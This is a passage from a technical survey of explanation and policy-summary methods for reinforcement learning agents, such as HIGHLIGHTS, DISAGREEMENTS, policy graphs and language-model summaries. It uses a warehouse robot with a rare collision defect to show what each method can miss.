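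The students also explored an agent that could carry two boxes but had learned to carry only one at a time. They said the explanations helped them understand this, and one mentioned the "why not" question in particular. Three HIV researchers tried the system with an agent that recommended drug treatments. They also interpreted the explanations correctly, although one suggested adding more annotations for people without a background in computer science.

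### Asking questions through a language model

Language models have made it practical to accept free-text queries again. In an early example, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) condenses observations of an agent's states and actions into a description and gives it to a language model. Users can then ask for clarification or ask counterfactual questions. The paper reports that people found the explanations as helpful as those written by a human expert.

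Later systems use language models mainly to choose and run other explanation tools. *TalkToAgent* divides this work between five copies of a language model, each with its own instructions. A coordinator interprets the question and picks a tool, and an explainer describes the result in words. If the question requires new code, such as a different controller to compare with the agent, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger suggests corrections.

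The researchers tested the coordinator on 90 questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The table shows how often the coordinator chose the wrong type of explanation, with and without sample questions in its instructions.

| Model | Errors with samples | Errors without samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.7% | 8.2% |
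| GPT-4.1-nano | 11.3% | 15.0% |

Some of these errors were harmless. Most involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in extracting the details of each request, such as times and voltages. Writing new controllers was less reliable. Without the debugger, the system often repeated the same coding error until it ran out of attempts. Adding the debugger reduced both attempts and failures.

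Real users might see more errors, because the researchers prepared the questions to fit the available tools. Participants in ASQ-IT's pilot studies, who had no such guidance, made much vaguer requests. The error rates also count only errors in choosing a tool. The researchers judged the written explanations by discussing examples, without scoring them or testing them on users.

*TalkToAgent* answers questions about particular moments, so the warehouse manager could ask why the robot drove on in state 111 but not whether it ever drives at people. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) handles broader questions by using a language model to translate them into SQL, a standard language for searching databases. The search runs on the agent's recorded states and actions, and a separate program groups similar results and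 describes them using a template. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for writing the answer, but all left out some of the information.

Restricting the language model to translation makes its mistakes easier to check, provided the user can see the translated query. If not, a mistranslation may be hard to notice, because the user gets a correct answer to a different question. If the model dropped the word "people" from "When do you drive at people?", the answer would describe the robot's normal driving and look reassuring. Amitai and colleagues are considering a language model for ASQ-IT, but warn that removing the menus' limits on queries could make the system less reliable.

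Even if the question is translated perfectly, the answer depends on how the manager words it. If the manager asks when the robot drives at people, every matching record is an example of state 111, and the answer is "battery low, person and parcel". If the manager asks only when the robot goes, 111 accounts for less than 1% of the matches. Terra and colleagues' program would probably group 111 with 001, the more similar of the other two states, and then discard the rarest cases in each group. If it kept the most common 95%, only 001 would remain in that group, and the program would answer that the robot goes when the battery is fine and there is no person in the aisle.

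## Summaries made of selected moments

A query helps only if the user thinks of the right question. With a policy summary, the user doesn't have to ask anything, because a program chooses which parts of the agent's behaviour to show. The most common kind is a short video of clips from the agent's runs, from which the viewer has to work out the general pattern.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines the task as choosing k trajectories, each with l consecutive states and actions, from recordings of the agent. The limit k reflects how much time and effort a viewer can spare. A recording of 10,000 steps contains 250 separate clips of 40 steps, so there are about 7.8 billion ways to choose five of them. Most of these selections would be dull, like an hour of footage of a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir compare a good summary to the videos that sports scouts watch, except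 that a summary should include failures as well as successes.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. It scores the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available in s. Deciding whether to leave a motorway is important by this measure, because missing the exit can cause a long delay. Choosing between two city streets that take equally long is not.

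The program builds the summary while it simulates the agent. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it works like this:

1. The agent takes a step. The program adds the state and action to a running record of the last 40 steps and calculates the state's importance.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it replaces.
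3. Ten steps later, the program saves the running record as the clip for that state. The clip shows 29 steps before the important state and ten after it, to give the viewer some context.
4. After accepting a state, the program considers no others for 50 steps, so that clips don't overlap.
5. After 50 simulated games, the five clips that remain become the summary.

Because of the 50-step wait, the summary doesn't always show the five most important states. If a very important state comes 20 steps after a moderately important one, the program skips it. In return, the program never has to store or search full recordings.

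The basic algorithm can also fill a summary with near-identical clips. The warehouse robot spends 6% of its time in 010, its most important state, so repeated visits to 010 would soon take all five places. Amir and Amir therefore made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose a two-clip summary contains 010 (importance 16) and 101 (importance 10), and the robot reaches 011 (importance 15). The basic algorithm would replace 101 with 011. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 011 with 010, which differs from it by one predicate, and rejects 011 because it is less important. The viewer then sees the robot wait for a person and charge its battery, instead of waiting for people twice.

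### Why the defect comes last

The table shows how every state of the warehouse robot scores on the HIGHLIGHTS measure (highest minus lowest Q-value) and on two alternatives that other researchers have used.

| State (LPC) | Action | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest | Highest minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | wait | 16 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 011 | wait | 15 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 110 | charge | 14 | 10 | 8 |
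| 100 | charge | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 101 | charge | 10 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 001 | go | 4 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 000 | go | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 111 | go | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose each clip shows a single state and no state appears twice. A two-clip HIGHLIGHTS summary would show the robot waiting for a person in states 010 and 011, and the manager would probably conclude that the robot is careful around people. A seven-clip summary would show every state except the one in which the robot drives at someone.

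This happens because importance is calculated from the agent's own Q-values. A state scores highly if the agent expects at least one of its actions to go badly. In state 111, the robot wrongly expects a return of 5.0 from driving at the person. This error makes it drive on, and also keeps the state out of the summary because all three actions look about equally good to the robot. If it had learned a more realistic value of −9, the state's importance would be 13.8, the fourth highest.

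Changing the formula doesn't solve this. Amir and Amir warn that their measure may not suit tasks with many actions, because the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. Huber and colleagues, who combined summaries with saliency maps, instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions. With that measure, waiting and charging are nearly tied in 010, and the two-clip summary shows the robot charging twice. The manager gets a different impression of the same policy, but 111 still ranks last.

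Real clips last longer than one state, so the defect might appear by chance. Two 40-step clips contain 78 steps besides the two important ones. If the robot's visits to 111 were spread evenly over its runs, those steps would include at least one visit about a third of the time. Two clips picked at random would be just as likely to include one.

Amir and Amir recognise that a poor agent may fail to identify the states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. If a second robot had learned the value of −9, taking the higher of the two scores would move 111 up to fourth place. But if the second robot had also rarely encountered 111 in training, it might well have made the same mistake.

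*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) scores a state by how much the agent's reward would change if it switched to a baseline policy there. The manager's rule (charge if the battery is low, otherwise wait for people, otherwise go) could serve as the baseline. The robot acts differently from this rule only in state 111, so switching there should make the biggest difference, if the program calculates the rewards from how the warehouse works and not from the robot's estimates.

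### Choosing between Pacman players

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Pacman agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, chose which agent should play for them, and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, five random clips, and the first five clips of the agent's run. In the second, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

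The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if people chose correctly half the time with the weaker method.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Correct choices, if the weaker method gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 3.06 | 75% |
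| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 | 84% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 4.2 | 81% |

All these differences are statistically significant. The first clips did so badly partly because the best agent took more risks early in the game, which made it look reckless. Diversity helped only with the hardest choice, between the two weakest agents. Participants making that choice often mentioned a clip of the 200-game agent getting caught or of the 400-game agent eating ghosts.

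In the second experiment, participants chose much more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

People also rated how helpful the summaries were, and in the first experiment they significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the best agent. This may be because that agent had more skills to show. Amir and Amir also mention that the program may have picked worse moments for the less-trained agents because their Q-values were less accurate. If the second explanation is right, summaries are least reliable for less-trained agents, which most need checking.

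The experiments tested whether people could tell which Pacman agent was better overall. Those agents differed in general skill, whereas the warehouse robot acts competently in all but 0.5% of its time steps. A manager could correctly choose it over a much worse robot and still not know that it drives at people.

### Critical states and trust

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take control of it. They call a state critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average by more than a threshold. For agents without Q-values, they call a state critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is low, meaning that the policy strongly favours a few actions. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is almost certain of its action everywhere, which would make every state look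 critical. They therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting randomly where the choice of action makes little difference.

To make a summary, they recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical tenth of the states, grouped them into ten clusters, and showed the most critical state from each. For the warehouse robot, the most critical tenth would all be low-battery states in which it charges.

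In principle, the manager could learn something from the absence of 111. Huang and colleagues call such a state a false negative, meaning that a person considers it critical but the robot's policy doesn't mark it as critical. A user who noticed the gap would know to take control there. Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps in a study with 72 participants and the game Pong, using sets of critical states assembled by hand. One set was correct, and each of the others contained a single error. A sixth group saw no states and was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

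Seeing a wrong action in a critical state significantly lowered participants' trust, their willingness to use the policy, and their belief that it could manage without help, but a missing critical state did not. Participants who saw a set with a critical state missing tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). So people would probably react if they saw the warehouse robot drive at someone, but they might not be bothered if the summary left that state out.

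In the main study, 60 people judged two driving policies. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once every 640, but it also failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy. Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

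People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control of either policy. So the summaries made people trust the worse policy more, even though they also helped people see that it was worse. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the remaining failures are.

### Choosing examples for a modelled viewer

Importance scores ignore what a viewer will conclude from the clips. An alternative is machine teaching, which means choosing examples that will lead a learner to a known answer. Here the answer is the agent's policy π and the learner is a mathematical model of the viewer, M. The program looks for the set T of k examples that maximises

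ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

where π̂(T, M) is the policy that the modelled viewer would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar it is to the real one.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, model a viewer who works out what a self-driving car values and predicts its behaviour from that. Working backwards from behaviour to a reward function is called inverse reinforcement learning. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its progress and its distance from other cars. The viewer starts with a belief about the weights θ and updates it after seeing each trajectory ξ:

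P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

At each stage, the program adds the traffic situation that most raises the probability of the true weights. It stops after ten situations, or earlier if no other situation helps. A car that cuts in front of another shows that it puts speed ahead of caution. Aggressive and cautious cars would both move into an empty lane, so seeing a car do that reveals almost nothing about its priorities.

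A perfect reasoner would rule out any weights for which the observed trajectory wasn't exactly optimal. People can't judge this so precisely, so Huang and colleagues also tried models that allow approximate matches. Some keep a set of weights if the trajectory it predicts is close enough to the observed one. Others lower its probability gradually as the distance between the two trajectories grows. People learned significantly better with one approximate model than with the exact one, and about as well with the others as with the exact one. The best results came from combining an approximate model with a requirement to show every driving strategy, such as merging in front and merging behind.

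This approach assumes that the agent acts optimally for its reward function, which the warehouse robot doesn't do in state 111. A viewer who correctly inferred from other clips that collisions carry a large penalty would expect the robot to wait or charge there. Showing them state 111 might not help either, because they could take the mistake as evidence that the reward function puts more weight on deliveries than on safety.

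*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) added a model of a viewer who predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states, without considering its goals. This is a form of imitation learning. The program therefore picks the examples that lead this viewer to make the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

Suppose someone viewing a summary of the warehouse robot predicts its action in each missing state by copying the action from the most similar state shown, and guesses if there is a tie. Whichever four states the summary shows, this viewer will make at least one mistake on average in predicting the other four. If it shows the four states without a parcel, the viewer makes one mistake, which is to expect the robot to charge in 111. Showing the four states with a parcel reveals the defect but also leads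 to one mistake, because the viewer then expects the robot to drive at people in 110 too. If the program weights each mistake by how often the robot is in that state, it chooses the summary without the defect, because the robot spends less time in 111 than in 110.

Lage and colleagues then tested what happens when the real viewer reasons differently from the model. They made summaries for each kind of viewer in two tasks: choosing treatments for simulated HIV patients and moving around a grid of coloured tiles. After seeing a summary, 147 people predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of simulated viewers.

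| Task | Summary made for a viewer who | Simulated viewer who copies | Simulated viewer who infers goals | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | copies | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | infers goals | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | copies | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | infers goals | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Simulated viewers did very badly when a summary was made for a different way of reasoning than their own. For people, this mismatch mattered in the HIV task, where summaries made for copying worked significantly better. In that task, 78% of participants described comparing the new cases with similar ones, and only one described reasoning about the purpose of a treatment. The type of summary made no difference in the grid task, where 27% described reasoning about goals and 15% described copying. Participants who reasoned about goals got 66% right, compared with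 27% for those who copied.

The participants' averages were all above chance (25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid) but well below what a matched simulated viewer achieved, partly because people paid attention to different features. Some thought the agent in the grid was heading for the centre, although they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to tile colours. A program can't easily allow for this, because viewers of the same summary may reason in different ways. Researchers are still working on the viewer models, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes a fully Bayesian way to choose the demonstrations.

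### Rare, uncertain and unfavourable moments

Machine teaching looks for typical examples of what the agent is trying to do. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) wanted to show how well an agent does its task and where it might need help. Their program analyses the agent's history to find several kinds of notable moment, which they call interestingness elements.

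| Element | What the program looks for | Example from the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | States with the most visits | 000 |
| Infrequent situations | States with the fewest visits | 111 |
| Certain executions | States in which the agent strongly favours few actions | 110 |
| Uncertain executions | States in which it spreads its choices evenly | 111 |
| Maxima | States worth at least as much as any state that follows them | 001 |
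| Minima | States worth no more than any state that follows them | 110, 111 |
| Sequences | Likely paths from a minimum to a maximum | A path from 111 to 001 |

The program measures uncertainty by the evenness of the action probabilities:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

where pᵢ is the probability of action i and N is the number of actions. Evenness is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all of them equally often. Sequeira and Gervasio estimate the probabilities by counting the agent's past actions, including those from training if the user wants. The trained warehouse robot always takes the same action in each state, so counts from after training would give 0 everywhere. They also suggest using the Q-values. Converting these to probabilities with the softmax function gives 0.99 for state 111, far above the next-highest value of 0.53 for state 010.

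State 111 has a small gap between its Q-values, so it comes last in a HIGHLIGHTS summary and first among the uncertain states. But uncertainty doesn't always indicate a problem, since an agent may have two equally good routes to the same place. A search for rare states would become less useful with thirty predicates, because thousands of states might tie at one visit each. To avoid repetition, the program multiplies the largest and smallest distances between any two clips in a set, and keeps the set with the highest product. The product is zero if two clips show the same state.

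To test the elements, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger. The best one reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away and lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, while the others received 200. In 2,000 games it never died there, but it also never completed the first level.

In the user study, people who saw only good moments or only bad ones could form the wrong expectations about an agent. Frequent and infrequent situations gave participants an accurate idea of the agent's general ability, and short sequences from a difficult moment to a success conveyed its strategy well. These results support mixing several kinds of clip, although a summary of fixed length then has room for fewer of each.

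### Showing where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents could watch a separate summary of each, but the summaries may look alike because good agents tend to consider the same states important and act similarly in them. Suppose the warehouse manager retrains the robot so that it charges in state 111 and correctly estimates the value of driving on as −9. The two-clip HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the old and new robots would be identical, because 010 and 011 would still have the highest scores.

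*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that summarises the differences between two policies. One agent, the leader, acts in a simulator. At every state, the program checks which action the other agent would choose. If the two agents' choices differ, the program lets the other agent act from that state for a few steps, records the result, and restores the simulation so that the leader can continue. After several runs, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.

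The two agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the program rescales each agent's values to lie between 0 and 1. It then ranks the disagreements by the difference between the estimated values of the two final states, as COViz does, but it estimates each state's value by adding both agents' values. A disagreement about whether to overtake on the left or the right gets a low score if both cars soon end up in the same place. The final video shows both agents' paths together.

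The old and new warehouse robots disagree only in state 111. In 10,000 steps with the old robot as leader, the program would find about 50 disagreements, all showing the defect. The Q-values now affect only how the state ranks against other disagreements, not whether it can appear. However, the method needs a second agent that handles 111 correctly, because the program would find no disagreements if both robots drove at the person.

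Amitai and Amir compared their method, DISAGREEMENTS, with HIGHLIGHTS in two studies. In the first, 74 people tried to identify the better agent in pairs drawn from three Frogger agents, whose average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries did poorly. Their comments suggest that the best agent looked indecisive because of a single clip in which it jumped back and forth between logs. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs.

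The second study asked 45 people which of two driving agents cared more about a given goal, such as keeping its distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents, but mostly because all the clips in one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show the agent in the bottom lane, although it had no reward for driving there. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, because its clips showed an agent driving fast with no cars ahead of it, so it seemed not to care about distance. With only five clips, a coincidence can easily look like a habit with either method. Participants had no clear preference between the two.

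When there is no second agent, the program can compare an agent's preferred action with its second-best one. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) calls the resulting clips contrastive highlights. The procedure and the ranking are the same as in COViz, so a clip of state 111 could again get a score of 0 despite the collision.

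## Summaries made of graphs, plans and text

A program can describe the agent's general behaviour with a graph of which situations follow which, a plan or a paragraph of prose, instead of clips. Such a description can cover thousands of recorded steps, but only by grouping different states and treating each group as a single state. Whether the warehouse robot's defect stays visible depends on which states are grouped together.

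### Grouping states into a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and has a similar expected return. Each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to another. The method needs a deterministic policy, some recorded transitions and the value of each state, which is the Q-value of the action the agent takes there.

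The program first discards any recorded step in which the agent did something its finished policy wouldn't do, so it can reuse recordings from training. It groups the remaining states by action. Within each group, it measures how much each true-or-false feature matters:

importance = |q₁ − q₀| × √(p₁ × p₀)

Here q₁ is the average value of the recorded states in which the feature is true, and p₁ is their share of the group. q₀ and p₀ are the same quantities for the states in which the feature is false. The program finds the group and feature with the highest importance, splits that group on that feature, and repeats until no importance exceeds a threshold.

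The warehouse robot chooses to go in three states, 000, 001 and 111, which have values of 10, 12 and 5. In a recording of normal operation, the battery is low in only 0.7% of the steps where the robot goes, so the battery's importance is 5.93 × 0.081 = 0.48. The parcel's importance is 0.95. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso use in their tests, the program makes no splits. The graph has three nodes (go, wait and charge), and the defect is not visible within the "go" node.

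Now suppose the recording contains all eight states equally often. The battery's importance rises to 6 × 0.47 = 2.8, and state 111 gets its own node, even though the policy and its Q-values haven't changed. HIGHLIGHTS ranks 111 last, but this method compares values between states, and even the mistaken value of 5 is far enough below 10 and 12 to stand out.

The graph also depends on the threshold. Topin and Veloso recommend setting it to the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. For the robot, that gap is 0.2, in state 111, and the graph would then have seven nodes for eight states. If the recording lacked state 111, the rule would give a threshold of 1.

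Even a separate node can have an incomplete description. The program describes each node by its action and the features it split on. Among the three states in which the robot goes, a low battery and a person in the aisle both occur only in 111, so the two features have the same importance and the program splits on whichever it checks first. If it checks the battery first, the description is "goes when the battery is low", which omits the person. Topin and Veloso blame this kind of splitting, on one feature at a time, for most of the errors their method made in identifying relevant features.

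### Predicting several steps ahead

The program estimates an edge's probability as the share of recorded steps in one group that led to another. Suppose the robot enters 111 only from 011, when its battery runs low while it waits with a parcel, and this happens 50 times in 10,000 steps. The graph puts 011 and 010 in the same node, which accounts for 1,200 steps, so the edge from waiting to the defect has a probability of about 4%. The actual probability is 8% when the robot has a parcel and zero when it doesn't.

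Predicting several steps ahead means multiplying such averages along a path, which assumes that the next node depends only on the current one. This Markov assumption can fail for groups of states even when it holds for the original states. In the tests, predictions of the agent's later actions were consistently correct in deterministic environments but became steadily less accurate with each further step in stochastic ones.

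The test environment was a production task in which making one item uses up others. With 15 items there are 32,768 combinations, and the program correctly classified features as relevant or irrelevant over 93% of the time after seeing a tenth of them. As the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. This is encouraging for policies with a regular structure, but Topin and Veloso calculated their policies with value iteration, an exact method that finds the best policy given the environment's rules. Their agents therefore had no rare mistakes, so the experiment couldn't test whether the graph would preserve them.

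### Putting words on the nodes

Topin and Veloso did not report a user study of their graphs. The first evidence on whether people can read them comes from Liu, McCalmon and colleagues' *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023), which used the graphs as a baseline for a method called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries). CAPS labels each node in words, and the 2023 paper adds counterfactuals to an earlier version of the method.

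The user supplies predicates such as "moving left quickly", and the program records at most 500 steps of the agent. It groups them with CLTree, a clustering algorithm that scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. Regions that the tree classifies as mostly real points become the graph's nodes. Cutting the tree closer to its root gives fewer, larger nodes, so a user can choose between a coarse graph and a detailed one. By default, the program cuts the tree at the height that minimizes the sum of the error in the nodes' estimated values, the unpredictability of the agent's action within a node, and a penalty for each node.

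A predicate appears in a node's label if it is true in more than a set share of the node's states. The program joins predicates with "or" if they are mutually exclusive, and otherwise with "and" or "or" depending on how strongly they are correlated. Liu and colleagues chose a threshold because requiring a predicate to be true in every state, as they say Hayes and Shah's method does, often left nothing to report. For one node in a pole-balancing game, the stricter rule produced no label.

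In the warehouse example, the threshold can hide the robot's defect. A sample of 500 steps would contain two or three visits to 111. If CAPS put them in one node with the other states in which the robot goes, a threshold of 20% would give the label "battery fine and aisle clear, with or without a parcel". This label describes more than 99% of the node correctly, but it is wrong about the defect. The stricter rule would leave the label blank, because 000, 001 and 111 have no feature value in common. A blank label wouldn't help readers understand the robot's usual behaviour, but it also wouldn't falsely suggest that the robot goes only when the battery is fine and the aisle is clear.

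### Adding counterfactuals to the graph

CAPS generates counterfactuals at critical nodes, which are the 10% of nodes where the agent is most certain of its action. It forces a different action there and reports how long the agent then takes to finish and how likely it is to fail. State 111 would never count as critical, for the same reason that it comes last in a HIGHLIGHTS summary.

The failure probability is more promising because it doesn't rely on the agent's mistaken Q-values. It comes from a separate neural network, trained on about 100,000 observed states to predict whether failure follows. CAPS displays it on every node, critical or not. If state 111 had its own node, the probability there should be high. In a shared "go" node, though, the program would average it with those of the other states, and even certain failure in 111 would add less than one percentage point.

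Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on 163 online workers using Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Each worker saw one frame, picked the matching node, learned which node was correct, and predicted the car's next action.

| Explanation | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
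| Topin and Veloso's graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures, by Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Without a graph, people did far worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three actions, probably because the obvious move, accelerating towards the flag, is often wrong. The unlabelled graph only brought them up to roughly that level. CAPS helped a great deal, but the test mainly shows that people can find a labelled node and read the arrow leaving it. (The paper's abstract puts the comparison at 80% against 10%, but its results table gives 70% against 16%.)

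In a second study, students used the counterfactuals to ask "what if" questions about two agents. Their confidence that they understood the agent rose in 29% of cases and fell in 20% for a simple grid game, and rose in 48% and fell in 18% for Mountain Car. The abstract's figure of 68.2% for increased confidence matches neither game. The students gave their first rating before seeing any graph, and there was no comparison group to separate the two effects, so the gains may have come from the graph rather than the counterfactuals.

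### The steps that every successful run shares

A graph shows all the paths an agent might take. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarises a policy by the steps that its successful paths have in common. These steps are called landmarks, a term from automated planning. The paper defines a policy landmark as a fact, or an ordering of facts, that must hold in every possible run in which the policy reaches the goal from a fixed starting state.

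If the warehouse robot starts without a parcel and its goal is to make a delivery, "has a parcel" is a landmark, because the robot can't deliver a parcel before picking it up. Waiting for a person isn't a landmark, because in some runs the robot never meets anyone. The landmarks form a short list of subgoals. In user studies, Sreedharan and colleagues found that people also tended to choose landmarks when they summarised a policy.

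The definition of a landmark excludes the defect, however often it occurs. A run that ends in a collision doesn't reach the goal, so it doesn't affect the landmarks. If the person jumps aside and the delivery succeeds, the near miss still isn't a landmark, because other deliveries succeed without a near miss. Landmarks therefore suit a user who wants to know the agent's plan, but are of little use for learning what can go wrong.

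### One diagram for one episode

Landmarks also assume a single policy. In a decentralized team, each robot follows its own policy. The Hasse diagrams that Boggess and colleagues use to answer queries also serve as summaries of these policies.

Suppose three warehouse robots handle a large order. Robots 1 and 3 fetch a trolley, robot 2 clears the aisle, robots 1 and 2 load the trolley, and robots 2 and 3 deliver it. The program works through the robots' logs one at a time:

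1. Robot 1's log is "fetch, load". The program creates a node for each task, marks both with robot 1, and draws an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Robot 2's log is "clear, load, deliver". Loading already has a node, so the program adds robot 2 to it. It creates nodes for clearing and delivering and draws arrows from clearing to loading and from loading to delivering.
3. Robot 3's log is "fetch, deliver". Both nodes exist, so the program adds robot 3 to them and draws an arrow from fetching to delivering.
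4. The program removes the arrow it has just drawn, because the path from fetching through loading to delivering already implies that order.

The finished diagram also has a start node with arrows to fetching and clearing. No path connects those two tasks, so the diagram correctly does not specify which came first.

Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram made this way is correct and complete for the episode it describes. A diagram is correct if no path puts a robot's tasks in an order that contradicts that robot's log. Every arrow, and so every chain of arrows, shows that one task preceded another in the episode. If a path placed a robot's later task before its earlier one, the later task would have happened first, which is a contradiction.

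Complete means that each robot's full sequence of tasks appears along at least one path. The program first draws an arrow between every pair of consecutive tasks in a robot's log, which creates that path. It later removes an arrow only if another path connects the same two tasks, so a path through the whole sequence always remains. For robot 3, that path includes loading, a task it took no part in.

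Both properties require each task to happen only once per episode. A single robot that waited, drove and waited again would create a loop, so its repeated actions would need to be numbered first.

### What the size comparison leaves out

The diagrams are much smaller than the baseline, a set of abstract policy graphs, one for each robot. The table gives the figures for the largest version of each test environment.

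| Environment | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

However, each Hasse diagram covers one episode, while the baseline covers 100. In search and rescue, each of the 100 episodes produced a different diagram. Showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline uses.

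Boggess and colleagues suggest using the most frequent diagram to represent what the team might do in future, but each of the 100 diagrams here occurred only once. They also point out that the diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows, which they take as a sign of regularity, but two diagrams with eight arrows each can still differ in which robots did what and in which order. Each diagram faithfully describes one episode, but the proof doesn't extend to the policies that produced it.

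Their user study avoided the problem by showing the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, each with its estimated likelihood. The 20 participants saw a table of which robots did each task and a list of ordering rules in words, instead of diagrams. They answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another, and averaged 4.25 correct out of 6, compared with 3.1 for the baseline graphs.

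The difference is statistically significant, but it combines the effects of adding information about the team as a whole and switching from graphs to tables and sentences. The baseline also highlighted each robot's most likely sequence separately, and those sequences might not belong to the same plan. Participants rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

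### Letting a language model write the summary

The methods above fill in a fixed structure. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SySLLM, a system in which a language model writes a free-form description of the policy. SySLLM first turns the agent's recorded trajectories into text, using rules written for each environment. Each observation becomes a caption, such as one about a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and each action becomes a phrase such as "move forward". The model then receives this text along with the rewards, a description of the task and instructions for the summary.

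When a recording is too long for the model's input, the program divides it into parts, has the model summarise each one, and then has it summarise the summaries, repeating this if necessary.

The model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, so the program asks for several candidates. It converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists. It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and keeps the middle one. Admoni and colleagues reason that candidates near the average capture broad patterns, while those further away include more specific detail. This step compares the candidates only with each other, not with the recording, so it can't detect a false claim that they all contain.

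The approach has an advantage for the warehouse robot, because a language model has already learned that driving at people is bad and so could pick out state 111 whatever the robot's Q-values are. But it would have to detect two or three captions in every 500, mention them in the partial summaries, and keep them when condensing those summaries into a final text meant to capture recurring behaviour. Admoni and colleagues did not test this, because none of their nine agents had a planted fault.

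### Checking the text against experts

The test agents played five small grid games and Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model when the paper appeared, wrote the summaries. To evaluate them, the researchers had graduate students with reinforcement learning experience watch a 120-second video of each agent and write their own summaries, following the same instructions as the model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into single claims and compared the claims.

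Recall is the share of the experts' claims that also appear in the model's summary, and precision is the share of the model's claims that the experts supported. A partial match counts as half a match.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
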